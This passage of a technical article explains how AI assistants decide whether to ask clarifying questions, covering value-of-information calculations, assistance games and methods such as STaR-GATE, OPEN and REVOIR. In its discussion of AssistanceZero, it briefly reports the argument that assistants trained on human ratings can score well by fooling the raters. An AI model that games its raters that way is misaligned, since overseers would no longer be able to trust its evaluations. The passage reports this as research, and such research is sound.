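If the model doesn't ask, it should write the vegetarian recipe, even though most users eat meat, because giving a meat eater a vegetarian recipe is a less serious mistake than the reverse. If it asks and gets a truthful reply, it can always choose the right recipe, which is worth 1. The value of the information is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and the question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than that.

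In general, let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $a$ an action, $U$ its worth to the user and $y$ the reply to a question $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

A question's expected value, before subtracting the burden of asking it, can't be negative, because a rational assistant can always ignore the reply. It is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said. STaR-GATE's initial model may have been close to this case, since its answers barely improved when it was given the trained model's conversations.

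### Why reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Many methods instead choose the question with the highest information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. In the pasta example, asking about meat gains 0.88 bits. If half of all users prefer tea to coffee, asking which they prefer gains a full bit. A program that maximises information gain would therefore ask about drinks, even though the answer has zero value because it can't affect the recipe.

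The two measures can move in opposite directions even for a relevant question. If half of the users were vegetarians, asking about meat would yield a full bit of information, but the question's value would fall from 0.28 to 0.20 because the vegetarian recipe would be a better guess than before.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used information gain in a system called OPEN and tested it on news recommendations. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A statistical model keeps a range of estimates of how much the user cares about each feature. It searches the possible comparisons between two kinds of article, each described by two features, and picks the one whose answer should narrow the estimates most. GPT-4 puts this comparison into words, and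 the model updates its estimates based on the user's choice.

About 40 people tried each method for five minutes and then chose between real articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions of these choices than comparisons GPT-4 picked by itself. Given the same replies, OPEN's estimates also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did, which suggests that it helps to keep explicit track of what the user might want. OPEN is unlikely to ask about tea, because its features all describe news articles. But it doesn't calculate what a better recommendation is worth, so it has no basis for deciding when to stop, and the study used a five-minute limit instead.

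STaR-GATE's score lies between the two measures. The gold responses are fixed before training, so raising their average log-probability raises a lower bound on the information a conversation carries about them. Facts that have no bearing on the gold response therefore don't raise the score. But the score depends on how much easier the gold response becomes to predict, not on how much the user benefits. In the earlier pasta example, the reply about meat and the remark about lasagna each added 15 points, but only the reply about meat keeps the user from getting a recipe they can't eat.

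Zhang and colleagues ranked clarifying questions about ambiguous factual queries by their results. They also tried a score like STaR-GATE's, based on how probable the expected answers became. Ranking by results gave a higher F1 for Llama 2 (32.8, compared with 27.2) and Gemma (33.9, compared with 31.5), and about the same for Llama 3. The answers were only a few words long, so the comparison may not apply to a page of career advice.

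### Conversations as assistance games

A conversation involves a series of decisions about whether to ask a question, and each reply affects the next decision. The theory of assistance games covers such situations. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what the reward depends on. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it, so the designer doesn't have to reward learning or teaching separately.

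In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, and a robot that simply followed that choice would make 90 more, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the person loses 0.04 but can show the robot that it should make 50 of each, worth 50.

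Developers can't choose how users will behave, so they often fix a model of the user and look for the assistant's best response to it. This turns the game into a planning problem for the assistant alone, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The assistant can't see the user's goal, so it assigns probabilities to the possible goals, updates them as the user acts, and uses them to plan. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that shops for cake ingredients. The agent can ask a question, search the shop or check out, and the best plan balances the effort of learning more against the quality of the final basket.

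STaR-GATE has most of the parts of such a problem:

| Assistance game with a fixed user model | STaR-GATE |
|---|---|
| Goal that only the user knows | Persona |
| Model of the user's behaviour | Roleplayer |
| Shared reward | Log-probability of the gold response |
| Cost of asking | None |
| Choice of when to stop | None: the program picks the number of questions |

Andukuri and colleagues don't cite the work on assistance games. Later papers connect STaR-GATE to these games, notably *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which defines a conversational version of the game and compares STaR-GATE with it.

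STaR-GATE lacks both the option to answer immediately and a penalty for asking questions, and the model needs both to learn when a question isn't worth asking. With the option alone, a perfect planner would have no reason to stop asking, because extra information never makes the expected result worse when there is no penalty for getting it.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games are a better basis for training than human ratings. An assistant trained on ratings can do well by fooling the raters, and it has little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's actual goal. They also sketch a chatbot version, close to STaR-GATE's design, in which one language model would play a person with a task and another would judge at the end whether the task was done.

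In their own experiment, an assistant that couldn't see the plan helped players build a house in the video game Minecraft. It asked no questions and learned from the players' moves and corrections. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human.

That result depended on finding a realistic model of the player. After five minutes, real players had finished 42% of a house, while models trained purely to earn rewards had finished at least 96%. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual moves well but had finished less than 20%. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a model that combined the two approaches and had finished 44%. Assistance games therefore still depend on a realistic simulated person, as STaR-GATE depends on its Roleplayer.

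They also usually assume, as STaR-GATE does, that the user's goal is fixed from the start. Ma and colleagues point out that people often work out what they want during the conversation. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may settle on a vanilla cake for twelve and only later rule out dairy.

### Training a model to choose

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. They scored a direct answer by the share of simulated users it satisfied, and a question by the share who got the right answer after replying to it. They trained the model to choose whichever option scored higher, or the direct answer if the scores tied. Under this rule, a question is worth asking if the value of the information it gains is even slightly above zero.

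With Llama 2, the resulting model asked about 56% of queries and had an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of queries was chosen at random. A separate model that always asked scored 32.8. Even on queries with only one correct answer, always asking gave an F1 of 38.3, compared with 25.4 for a model that answered directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. But the simulated user could see the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but other replies could still have given hints. That would make asking look more useful than it is with someone who doesn't know the answer.

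Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, included the cost of asking in the reward:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot n - \beta \cdot w$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $w$ is the number of words in the final answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the penalties per question and per word. The model receives both values before it responds. It can answer directly, answer several interpretations of the query at once, or ask a question first. A question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than $\alpha$.

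Berant and colleagues use training similar to STaR-GATE's, but they first work out which sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, earns the highest average reward across many conversations. They then pick the best conversations that follow that sequence. This makes it less likely that a question enters the training data because of one lucky reply.

Before training, the model asked for clarification in 65% of conversations with clear general-knowledge queries and 67% of those with ambiguous ones. After training, it asked in 26% and 40%, and its accuracy improved on both kinds of query. It also asked less as the penalty for asking rose, even at penalties it hadn't seen in training, whereas the original model had asked more as the penalty rose. The experiment allowed at most one question per conversation, and the researchers set the penalties. A real assistant would have to work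 out how much a particular user minds being asked.

### Estimating the value during the conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate the value of a question at the moment the assistant might ask it, without training the model. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each possibility. The weighted average, minus any cost, is the value of answering now.
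3. The model proposes questions. For each one, it imagines what users with different goals would reply, updates the weights and estimates how good its answer would then be. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and replying.
4. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, the assistant asks it and starts again with the user's reply. Otherwise, it answers.

In the pasta example, the program would compare the value of answering, 0.72, with the value of asking, which is 1 minus the penalty for asking. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it sets up a later one.

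REVOIR can also allow for users who correct a bad answer. Suppose the model writes the meat recipe immediately, and vegetarians reply that they don't eat meat and then get the right recipe. If a correction lowers the value of the conversation by $k$ and a question lowers it by $c$, guessing first is worth $1 - 0.3k$ on average, compared with $1 - c$ for asking first. Guessing first is therefore better even when $k$ is three times $c$. This wouldn't apply if the mistake were hard to undo, such as an order for the wrong food.

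In tests on ambiguous factual queries, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification, counting both questions and corrections, once simulated users could correct its answers. The tests also included a version that chose questions by information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, both gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

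More reasoning was no substitute for this calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-mini to reason before choosing whether to ask or answer, and varied its reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to their first interpretation, not to consider whether the user meant something else.

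### How the methods compare on household tasks

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which an agent prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. It also proposes a training method, Reflection-DPO. A teacher model that sees the preferences shows what the agent should have done at each step, and the agent suggests a question that might have led it to the same action. The question becomes a training example if it makes that action sufficiently more probable.

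Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later ran REVOIR on the same tasks with the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. These are the results for users that the agents had not met before:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Model told never to ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| STaR-GATE variant | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples of other users | 49.5% | about 2 |
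| Model told to ask before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Teacher that sees the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The STaR-GATE variant did no better than the untrained model, but it did not test the full method. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the top third of runs by preferences satisfied, without using gold responses or their log-probability. They chose from only 192 runs, far fewer than STaR-GATE generates in one round. Ordinary fine-tuning on so little data may have been the main problem, because it also failed with Reflection-DPO's own examples, reaching only 34.9%.

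REVOIR asked about as few questions as the STaR-GATE variant but satisfied far more preferences. Better questions may be one reason, but REVOIR also made explicit guesses about the user's preferences and scored its plans against them using the test's own measure. In its best result, it could also draw on descriptions of other users' preferences. However, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask along the way. Language models played all the users, so these figures don't measure how many questions a real person would tolerate.

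*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well assistants work out what someone wants and when to stop asking, in a study that included real people. After talking to a user with a vague request, the assistant had to pick the intended task from 15 candidates. Across shopping, coding and office work, 14 recent models averaged between 22% and 32% with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after one or two turns.

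In a smaller shopping test with more specific requests, people acting as the assistant chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models guessed from the people's conversations instead of their own, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models' main weakness in this test was therefore getting the information rather than using it. The test covered only five products and used simulated users, although a separate check with real users gave similar results for three of the models.

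Dai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on the shopping task, with a reward that included a small penalty for each turn. Its success rate on vague requests rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, and the share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%.
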